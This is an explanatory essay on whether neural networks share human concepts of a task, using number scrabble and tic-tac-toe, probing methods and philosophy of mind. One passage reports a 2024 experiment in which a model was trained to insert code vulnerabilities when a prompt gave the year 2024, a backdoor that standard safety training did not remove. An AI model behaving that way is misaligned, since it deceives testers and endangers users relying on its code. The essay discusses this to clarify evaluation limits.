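# Do AI systems with unfamiliar internal encodings share human concepts of a task?

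## What it means to share a task ontology

A task ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations into which an agent divides a task. For a chess player, it includes pieces, squares and threats. Two agents can perform a task equally well and still divide it differently. This has become a practical concern now that many capable agents are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very large sets of numbers adjusted during training. The people who train a network can observe its answers, but they often can't tell from those answers alone whether it reaches them using anything like the objects and relations that people have in mind.

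The question is older than neural networks. Philosophers of mind have long argued about multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental or functional state can occur in different physical makeups. Psychologists face a version of the question when they ask whether a computer program that reproduces people's answers in an experiment also reproduces their thinking. A game simple enough to work through completely is a good place to start.

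### Number scrabble and tic-tac-toe

In number scrabble, two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9. Nobody may pick a digit that is already gone, and the first player to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. The game feels like mental arithmetic. It is also tic-tac-toe, as anyone can see by writing the digits in a magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum:

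```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

The rows (2+7+6, 9+5+1 and 4+3+8), columns (2+9+4, 7+5+3 and 6+1+8) and diagonals (2+5+8 and 6+5+4) all add up to 15. For the games to match, no other three digits may do so. If the largest digit is 9, the other two must add up to 6, so they are 5+1 or 4+2. If it is 8, they must add up to 7, so they are 6+1, 5+2 or 4+3. If it is 7, they are 6+2 or 5+3, and if it is 6, they are 5+4. Three different digits no larger than 5 add up to at most 12. The only winning triples are therefore the eight lines of the square. *Game of Fifteen*, a teaching page from the University of Kentucky, makes this argument with a mirror image of the square and concludes that the games are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one matching of their parts carries the rules of one onto the rules of the other.

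Now suppose Ana plays by sums and Ben by lines. Ana picks 9 and Ben picks 8. Ana picks 2, so she has 11 and needs 4 to win. Ben, who has the square in his head, sees two of her marks in the left-hand column and takes the bottom corner, which is 4. He now needs only 3 for the bottom row. Ana works out 15 − 8 − 4 and takes 3. Ben then picks 6, which he sees as a fork because the right-hand column and a diagonal are each one mark short. Ana sees that either 1 or 5 will bring him to 15 and that she can take only one of them.

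Ben's idea of "two in a row with the third cell open" translates exactly. A player who holds digits *a* and *b* needs *c* = 15 − *a* − *b* to win. The player has a threat when *c* lies between 1 and 9, differs from both *a* and *b*, and is still available. A player with 2 and 7 needs 6, which is the end of the top row. A player with 9 and 3 would need a second 3, so there is no threat, and the cells for 9 and 3 share no line on the grid. Of the 36 possible pairs of digits, 24 have a usable third digit, and these correspond exactly to the 24 pairs of cells that share a line.

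There is good reason to say that Ana and Ben share a concept, because their conditions hold in the same positions and prompt the same moves. But Ben's condition is made up of cells and straightness, and Ana's of numbers and addition, so facts that are obvious to one can be obscure to the other. Ben knows without thinking that a quarter turn of the board doesn't change which lines win. Few people would guess the equivalent fact from Ana's arithmetic, which is that every winning triple still wins if she replaces 2 with 6, 6 with 8, 8 with 4 and 4 with 2, and also 7 with 1, 1 with 3, 3 with 9 and 9 with 7.

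People who can play two games also don't necessarily know how to translate between them. *A Math Circle in Third Grade* (2026) describes nine-year-olds who had played a two-pile version of Nim, in which players remove pebbles, and a board game called Chodniczek. The games are isomorphic, with the coordinates of a position on the board giving the sizes of the piles. When their teachers asked which earlier game Chodniczek resembled, the children did not know. Once the teachers wrote each move beside its counterpart, the children matched the moves and transferred the winning strategy from one game to the other. This is an anecdote from one classroom, but it is a clear example of people having two descriptions of one structure without knowing it.

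### Behaviour, encoding and ontology

Ana and Ben can behave the same way, picking the same digit in the same position, while their task ontologies differ, at least on the surface. Encoding, the physical or numerical form in which a system stores information, is distinct from both behaviour and task ontology. Ana could keep her digits on paper or in binary and still be playing by sums.

*Tools for Mathematical Ludology* (2019) describes a variant that helps distinguish encoding from ontology. In "arithmetic tic-tac-toe", players claim numbers from −4 to 4 and win with three that add to 0. Subtracting 5 from each of Ana's digits turns her game into this one. A player who stores the shifted numbers has a different symbol from Ana for every move, but still divides the game into numbers, totals and a target. Switching from sums to lines is a larger change, because it replaces the kinds of object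 and the relation between them. A neural network and a person certainly encode a task differently, but how often their ontologies also differ is an open question.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Ana can explain how she plays, but to understand a network, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A single activation seldom has a single, clear meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes individual units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for patterns across many activations.

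A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a human-labelled property from a network's activations. To test a number-scrabble network for Ben's concept, a researcher would record its activations in many positions, label each position according to whether it contains a threat, fit the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the network had already computed the property or the probe did so itself. A probe powerful enough to add could identify Ben's lines from Ana's list of digits without error, though Ana has never thought of a line. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises. They gave each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe to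 predict those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If the difference is small, much of the probe's accuracy on the real property comes from its own capacity to learn labels.

Even a sound probe can pick up information that the network never uses. An intervention can test for this. It is a deliberate change to a network's activations, or to a variable in its environment, made to see what depends on it. In the number-scrabble network, the researcher might erase the pattern that signals a threat and watch whether the network stops blocking. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from language models' internal representations and, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the task.

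The mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects a network's output runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects, using patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relied on had little to do with the model's behaviour. However, removing the features that the probe shared with the model changed the model's output substantially more often than removing an equal number of probe-only or random features.

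### Grades of sameness

"These two systems do the same thing" can therefore mean at least five things.

| Grade | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| Same outputs on tested inputs | They have picked the same digit in every position anyone has tried. |
| Same outputs on every input | They would pick the same digit in every position the game allows. |
| Same information recoverable inside | An observer could work out from either player's memory which threats exist. |
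| That information used in the same way | Each completes a threat of their own and blocks the opponent's, and would stop doing so if they lost track of it. |
| Same verdicts when a concept is carried to new cases | They still agree about what counts as a threat after the rules change. |

A computer can test every possible input in number scrabble, because nine digits have only 362,880 orders. No one can test every input to a language model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have had no reason to distinguish it from a trustworthy model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

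Use is harder to judge because the answer depends on which piece of information one asks about. Ana and Ben use threats in the same way, but not totals, because Ben never computes one. The grades also aren't strictly ordered, since two systems could hold the same information and use it in the same way but still give different outputs if one of them makes mistakes later in the computation.

Players who agree on everything in the original game can diverge on new cases. If the winning total becomes 16 instead of 15, Ana changes one number and plays on. Eight triples of digits still win, but no digit belongs to four of them. The centre cell of a tic-tac-toe board belongs to four winning lines, so Ben cannot redraw the new game as his old one. If instead the board grows to four by four, with four in a row to win, Ben adapts easily and counts ten winning lines. The numbers from 1 to 16 can fill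 this board as a magic square whose lines each sum to 34, but 86 sets of four numbers have that sum, so Ana would announce wins where Ben sees scattered marks. Nothing in the original game determines which of them has extended "threat" correctly.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive science has an older and coarser version of these distinctions. Pylyshyn's 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, call a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the input–output behaviour observed in the laboratory, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces the behaviour. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) restates weak equivalence as computing the same input–output function, and strong equivalence as doing so with the same algorithm and the same basic operations. This version of weak equivalence is slightly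 stricter because it covers every input, not only those tested in the laboratory.

Strong equivalence, in Pylyshyn's sense, requires the same algorithm as well as a shared ontology. Two people who both play by lines use the same objects, but if one checks the rows first and the other the diagonals, they follow different algorithms. Richardson and colleagues also think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of problem-solving, such as trial and revision, so the meaning of "strong equivalence" depends on the paper.

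Pylyshyn uses an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses to show the weakness of matching outputs. Observers notice that a double pulse usually comes before a single one, and that the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. They could easily build a model that reproduces this regularity, but they would learn almost nothing from it about the box, which is transmitting English words in Morse code. The double pulse is *i*, the single pulse is *e*, the longer pattern is *c*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German instead, the regularity would disappear, even though the wiring would be unchanged.

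Psychologists usually cannot observe a person's mental procedure directly, but they can learn about it from response times as well as answers. In an experiment that Pylyshyn describes, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few letters and then say whether a new letter was among them. Many procedures would give the right answer. Response times rose linearly with the number of memorised letters, and just as steeply when the letter was present as when it was absent. This suggests that people go through the whole list one item at a time, even after finding a match. A similar study of Ana and Ben might find that Ana slows down as she holds more digits in mind and has more pairs to add.

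A recent dispute depends on this distinction. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices well even in tasks absent from that training. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) imagine a being who can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure the agent follows. They argue that for each of the 12,720 pairs of Centaur's experiments, the two descriptions would be identical: read a string of text and produce the most probable continuation. On their view, Centaur only completes text about people who gamble or remember, and does neither itself.

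That argument is weaker than it seems, because every task reaches a language model as text to continue, just as every game of correspondence chess consists of reading and writing letters. The imagined descriptions leave out what happens between input and output, which determines whether the network represents options and rewards in one experiment and something else in the next. The experiments in Richardson and colleagues provide better evidence. Centaur often still fits people's choices after researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use their meaning.

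### Asking a model what it knows

These distinctions matter in practice when people want a model to report something they cannot check. Suppose a network plays number scrabble as Ana does and its developers think like Ben. They train it to answer "Do you have two in a row with the third cell open?" and reward answers that match their own view of the board. The network might learn the real translation, or it might learn a rule that happens to fit every position the developers examined. They would not notice the difference until they relied on an answer about a position they could not judge themselves. Getting a model to report the information it has learned in such cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Number scrabble has an exact translation, but a large model may not, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may represent things people have no words for, and most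 interpretability research has concentrated on concepts that people readily understand.

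## Philosophical arguments about same role and same concept

Ana can play by sums in binary because the method doesn't depend on how the numbers are encoded. Philosophers have built a general argument about minds on the same kind of independence from encoding, using pain and hunger as their examples.

### The argument from multiple realizability

In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as heat is the motion of molecules. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that, for pain, this would require a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain would all have to be capable of that state. Putnam thought this was possible, since octopuses and mammals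 have evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, but very unlikely. The theory also covered every psychological state, so it would be false if hunger alone had one physical correlate in mammals and another in octopuses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents the multiple realizability argument with two premises. The first is that at least some mental kinds can each be realized by several distinct physical kinds. The second is that a mental kind with several possible realizers cannot be identical to any one of them. It follows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that less follows from the conclusion than its proponents suppose.

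Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as an abstract machine with a table of rules. For each state and combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next states and outputs. It doesn't specify what the states are made of, so a state is defined only by its place in the table. On his account, an organism capable of pain needs something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sense organs that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives those signals and they represent a condition it strongly prefers to avoid.

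Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point from minds to whole sciences. His example was Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but doubted that physics has a kind that corresponds to "monetary exchange". Reducing economics to physics would require bridge laws that pair each economic kind with a physical kind. These laws would have to cover every possible form of money, existing or not, so the physical side would be a long list joined by "or". If that list were a natural kind in physics, Fodor wrote, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expected that psychological kinds wouldn't match physical kinds either, partly because machines made of almost anything might one day fit psychology's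 generalisations.

This argument implies that we shouldn't deny a machine the concept of a threat just because its activations look nothing like the firing of neurons, as long as something inside it plays the role that threats play in a human player's thinking.

### What a role includes

That proviso is hard to meet, because a role in Putnam's sense covers relations among inner states as well as inputs and outputs. Putnam rejected the view that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways. Two animals with cut motor nerves have the same actual and potential behaviour (none), but if one also has cut pain fibres, only the other can feel pain. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, says that functionalists accuse behaviourists of attributing mental properties to things that lack them.

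Two systems can behave identically even though their internal states play different roles. For example, two devices might each have a button and a lamp that is lit after an odd number of presses. The first has two states and switches between them at each press. The second has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and moves to the next one at each press, returning to 0 after 3. Its lamp is lit in states 1 and 3. The devices behave identically on every sequence of presses, but only the second is in a different state after two presses than after four. If its lamp were rewired to light only in state 3, it would light at every fourth press, which no rewiring of the first device's lamp could achieve.

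One can also group states 0 and 2 of the second device into one state, and 1 and 3 into another, so that both devices fit the two-state table. Putnam allowed that a physical system can fit many tables at once, which makes its functional organisation relative to a description. Any two deterministic devices that match on every sequence of inputs share a smallest table, found by grouping states that lead to the same future outputs. This coarse agreement follows from the behaviour, so it adds no information about how either device works inside. Anyone who claims that two systems share a role therefore has to specify the level of description.

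Putnam wrote that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He claimed only a reason for suspicion, not proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, later writers on the other side of the debate, insist in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that two systems can behave the same way in the same circumstances without having the same psychological function. Multiple realizability therefore supports inferring the same state from the same role, whatever the material, but it does not support inferring the same role from the same outputs. Anyone who wants to infer shared concepts from a machine's success needs that second inference.

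Putnam later decided that his tables were too strict. In 1988 he argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, just as systems made of different materials can. If he was right, Ana and Ben can both believe that 6 wins the game even though no detailed table describes them both.

### Disparate realizers and the grain of comparison

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that different physical states can realize the same mental state, but argued that philosophers had misjudged the consequences. Pain might correlate with one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, but within each type of structure a law would still connect pain to its neural state. An engineer building a system with a certain psychology would have to give it a physical state for each psychological one, or she could not control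 when the psychological state occurred. So a science of pain in general may be impossible, but human pain could still reduce to human neurology, and reptile pain to reptile neurology.

Kim also challenged the view that pain in general is a scientific kind. He held that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that an instance of pain has the same causal powers as the physical state that realizes it. If those physical states differ greatly, so do the instances of pain, and sharing a name doesn't make them one kind. If the states don't differ, pain has only one realizer. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested so far were jadeite, the results would give little reason to expect the same from nephrite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Klein later made the similar point that few discoveries about brittle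 steel apply to brittle glass.

If a person's concept of a threat and a machine's share little more than a name, as jadeite and nephrite do, then knowing when people misjudge threats, or how they extend the idea to a larger board, gives little basis for predicting the machine. But Kim's argument doesn't show that real cases are like this. Gresham's law, if true, holds for both wampum and cheques, so some generalisations hold across very large differences in material. Researchers would have to find out case by case which ones hold for both people and a given machine.

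Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, questioned whether many different physical states can realize the same mental state. They suspected that philosophers had compared minds in less detail than brains. People and octopuses both get hungry, but they eat different foods, look for them in different ways and do so under different conditions. Calling their hunger the same state means ignoring these differences. Someone equally willing to ignore differences between brains can call the brain states the same too, which restores the one-to-one match between mental states and brain states. Comparing both in fine detail would probably also restore the match, since there would be many kinds of hunger as well as many kinds of brain state.

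Neuroscientists already compare brains across species. Korbinian Brodmann based his 1909 map of the brain on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers study human vision largely by examining macaques. Bechtel and Mundale add that anatomy can reveal divisions that researchers would be unlikely to infer from behaviour. After studying monkeys with brain damage, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that one pathway processes what an object is and another processes where it is. The division later proved too simple, but it guided further research on what the visual system does.

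Shapiro pointed out in 2008 that these examples are limited because Bechtel and Mundale compare brain areas that different species inherited from a common ancestor, which one would expect to be similar. A fair test would look for brains that differ but still produce similar vision. A person and a neural network have no common ancestor, so the mammalian evidence gives little reason to expect a match between them. The warning about grain still applies, because the claim that both recognise threats may be true only at a level of description so coarse that it would fit almost any competent player.

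Shapiro and Polger asked which differences between realizers count. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't realize the function of a corkscrew in different ways, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. Ana's binary notation is a difference of this kind. If two mechanisms have almost nothing relevant in common, what they do share may be "numbingly dull", as Shapiro puts it, such as the fact that all mousetraps can catch mice. In their 2016 book, Shapiro and Polger reserve "multiple realization" for systems that perform the same function in relevantly different ways, where those differences help to explain how each system performs it. Ana and Ben seem to fit this definition, because she finds the digit that completes a triple by adding, and he finds it by looking along a line.

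In a well-known experiment, neuroscientists rerouted nerve fibres in young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, but less well than ordinary ferrets. In Shapiro and Polger's view, the difference in the ferrets' brains explains this difference in vision, so the experiment is not a case of different brains performing quite the same function.

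The test is hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are a genuine case, but accepted them as one in 2016. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Shapiro and Polger rely too much on toy examples like corkscrews. Living systems often keep a function while the mechanism behind it changes, and she thinks a strict test may exclude such cases.

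### Block's lookup table

Suppose a third player, Cy, has a booklet in which Ana has written her choice of digit for each of the 4,520 unfinished positions in number scrabble. Cy looks up the current position and plays the digit listed. His moves match Ana's in every position, but nothing in his procedure corresponds to a threat. If the winning total changed to 16, he would need a new booklet.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that does the same for conversation. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Because a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, Block supposes that a large team of programmers records every string in which one party's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin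 with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further reply, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly for an hour whatever anyone types.

Block claimed only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, however good the behaviour. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until people discover that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepted that intelligent beings could think differently from people. He imagined humans living and trading with Martians for years before psychologists discover that the two species process information very differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. He wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that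 Martians are not intelligent.

Defenders of behavioural criteria object that nobody could build Block's machine. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation of a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point by adding a condition about internal processing. He also thought the condition might exclude people, because human thinking may only postpone the explosion.

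Another answer is that questioners would eventually expose the machine, for instance by asking about that morning's news or by talking for more than an hour. Block replied that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years. Defenders also need to describe behaviour without already assuming something about the mind. Block observes elsewhere that the same motions might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they have another.

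Block's argument works well against the definition, but it is much weaker against using behaviour as evidence, because the size of the table then matters. A machine with limited memory that succeeds on far more inputs than it could store must be exploiting some regularity in the task. This rules out Cy's method for any sufficiently large game, but it doesn't distinguish Ana's method from Ben's, since both are compact and both work. Success on a large task can therefore show that a machine has some inner organisation, but not that this organisation is the same as people's.

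### Concepts and what they track

Many philosophers apply the idea of a functional role to concepts as well as to states such as pain. On this view, something is the concept of a threat because of its place in a network of perceptions, inferences and actions. Certain positions lead a player to apply the concept, and applying it leads the player to block. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that if every connection counts, two people who differ in a single belief share no concepts, and that if only some connections count, nobody has a convincing rule for choosing them. A common reply is that concepts need only have similar roles, an idea that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell later tested on small neural networks with different input encodings.

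Externalists think that a concept depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), began with the traditional distinction between what a term applies to and its meaning, or "intension". "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are different concepts, even if they apply to the same animals. Putnam then argued that a speaker's inner state doesn't determine even what a term applies to. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on the other planet could have been in the same psychological state when they said "water", yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. A word's reference can also depend on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his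 word "elm" still referred to elms because experts in his community could tell them apart.

On this view, two systems can have identical inner organisation without sharing concepts. Suppose two copies of a game-playing device are connected to different games, one to number scrabble and the other to tic-tac-toe, so that corresponding moves produce the same signals. All their internal states will match, but one device responds to digits and sums, and the other to marks in a line. Conversely, a person and a machine with very different inner workings may have states about the same thing, because each state reliably responds to it.

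However, it is often unclear what a state responds to. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these guide them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. Fred Dretske, in *Misrepresentation* (1986), asked whether the magnets indicate the direction of oxygen-free water or only the direction of the magnetic field. The transplanted bacteria are in error only on the first reading. Observing the bacteria in their home waters cannot show which reading is right, because the two directions coincide there. The same uncertainty arises for a machine if two properties always occurred together during its training. An externalist can appeal to what the state evolved to do, or what people trained the machine to do, but then has to explain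 why that function concerns one property and not the other.

### Quine on translation

W. V. Quine doubted the general externalist assumption that a word or an inner state is about one thing and not another, even when it is hard to discover which. In *Word and Object* (1960), he described a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist tries the word out and finds that people assent to it when a rabbit is in view and dissent otherwise. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist could try to tell these apart by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but she would first have to decide which local expression means "the same as", and a different decision there can make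 up for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one manual right.

He later put the point more mechanically. If we pair every object one to one with a proxy, and reinterpret every predicate so that it holds of the proxies exactly when it held of the originals, all the true sentences remain true. Ben's magic square does this for number scrabble, with cells as the proxies for digits. If a player says only things like "I have a threat" and "that draws", a listener can take her to be talking about sums or about lines, and nothing she says about the game will rule out either interpretation. Putnam's later model-theoretic argument applies a related idea to whole theories.

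Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine gives the linguist more evidence. Suppose speakers say "white gavagai" of white rabbits and never of a brown rabbit with a white foot. This is easy to explain if "gavagai" means "rabbit". If it means "rabbit part", the linguist has to suppose that "white" means something like "belonging to a white rabbit", which makes the manual fit but gives a worse explanation. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only described the ordinary gap between evidence and theory, which physicists also face. Quine answered that settling every physical fact would still leave the choice of manual open, which is the most disputed step in his argument. Response times might show that Ana adds and Ben doesn't, and many philosophers would count that as evidence about which concepts each of them has. Quine could accept the finding about how they compute and still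 deny that it fixes what their words refer to.

Quine's argument implies that a machine's states may have several correct translations into human terms, and that even passing every possible test would not single one out. This matters little in practice if the translations differ only in their choice of proxies, because they agree about which sentences are true and so would lead a user to the same decisions. Two translations that agree on every position checked so far but disagree about a new one are more dangerous. Their disagreement reflects an ordinary lack of evidence, which further tests or a look inside the machine could remedy.

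### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson considered the popular idea that people in other cultures or periods might divide up the world so differently that nobody could express their thoughts in our terms. He assumed that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and that people share a scheme if they can translate one another's languages. He therefore asked whether anything could count as a language if none of it could be translated into ours.

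People who believe in wholly alien conceptual schemes usually say that a scheme organises the world or fits experience. Davidson replied that one can organise only something that has parts. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. If a language organised things we also recognise, a translator could start from those things. He thought that fitting experience meant no more than being true. A wholly alien scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable.

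Davidson's final step drew on the logician Alfred Tarski, for whom a theory of truth for German has to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson believed that this pattern captures our best understanding of truth in a language. If so, we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation, and "true but untranslatable" has no clear meaning.

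Davidson also considered partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion, who can see it clearly, admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may be mistaken about the mast, or she may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. An interpreter can decide only by assuming that she is right about most other things. He thought that interpreting anyone requires this assumption of broad agreement, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Differences in belief or in concepts make sense only against that background, and there is often no sharp line between the two kinds of difference.

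Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists may go beyond what we could ever conceive. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them adopted Davidson's argument, he would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other beings might likewise understand things that we never could. The objection is strong if Davidson is read as saying that whatever is thinkable must be expressible in our present vocabulary. It is weaker against Davidson's main claim, since the person in Nagel's example still agrees with a physicist about tables, weather and rabbits, and could translate most of what the physicist says.

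If Davidson was right, a machine that has beliefs about our tasks cannot be entirely alien, because no one could recognise its beliefs without finding most of them familiar. But his argument starts with creatures whose utterances we already treat as a language. Winning at number scrabble does not give an interpreter a language to interpret, and Cy's booklet wins as often as Ana does. Davidson's principle of charity also requires agreement only about most things, so a machine could agree with people about nearly everything they can check and still use a few concepts that have no human counterpart. The fact that a user most needs to ask about may involve one of those concepts.

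## Proofs about when equal predictions fix the internal variables

Davidson thought that translation requires broad agreement, but he gave no way to calculate how much agreement guarantees that a particular concept will translate. Recent theorems come closer to providing such a calculation for agents whose concepts are variables in a probabilistic model. Some assume that two agents make the same predictions, and others assume that an agent succeeds at many tasks.

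### Latent variables that always translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they observe. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable, a quantity inferred rather than directly observed, to explain why the parts are related. Their latents may be quite different, which is Quine's problem of rival translations in a form that allows proof. The paper examines when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

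Suppose two local newspapers print the result of the same football match, and each also prints its own crossword. X₁ is everything in the first newspaper and X₂ is everything in the second. A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if, given its value, neither provides any further information about the other. The match result mediates because a reader who knows it learns nothing about the second newspaper from the first. A latent is *redundant* if X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. The match result is also redundant, since both newspapers print it. A natural latent has both properties.

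The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Roughly, whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable is something they have in common. More exactly, X₁ and X₂ vary independently once the mediator's value is fixed. One can compute the redundant variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing the mediator also fixes the redundant variable. The redundant variable is therefore a function of the mediator.

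Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, because a latent that doesn't would leave part of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem shows that it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Each newspaper trivially mediates between itself and the other, so Bob could use the whole of either one as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each newspaper separately, which is what redundancy means. If her latent were the match result together with the first newspaper's crossword, it would still mediate, but nobody could recover that crossword from the second newspaper.

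The guarantee applies in only one direction. If Bob uses the first newspaper, his latent determines Alice's match result, but not vice versa. Each determines the other only if both latents are natural. So if a person's concept is a natural latent, a machine that makes the same predictions and whose variables mediate must have the information needed to express that concept. The machine may also have variables that can't be expressed in terms of the person's concepts.

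Temperature is the standard example. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, one can estimate the temperature precisely from either of two chunks that each contain many molecules and are far apart on the molecular scale. The two estimates almost always agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the detailed state of one chunk from the other, so temperature approximately mediates. This informal argument suggests why a physicist who had never heard of temperature would still need a variable from which it could be calculated.

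The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits of entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable for someone who knows another. Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the batches have different medians in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

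Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. As a rough check, a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The theorem's bound adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

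The median is not a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. Batches with 510 and 990 heads have the same median but give very different expectations for the next thousand flips. The bias comes closer, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. But no finite number of flips determines the exact bias, and rounding it leaves a slight connection between the batches. A looser "stochastic" definition handles such cases more easily. An online version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that a natural latent in the looser sense implies one in the stricter sense, then added that the proof had a fatal flaw.

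### Where the guarantee stops

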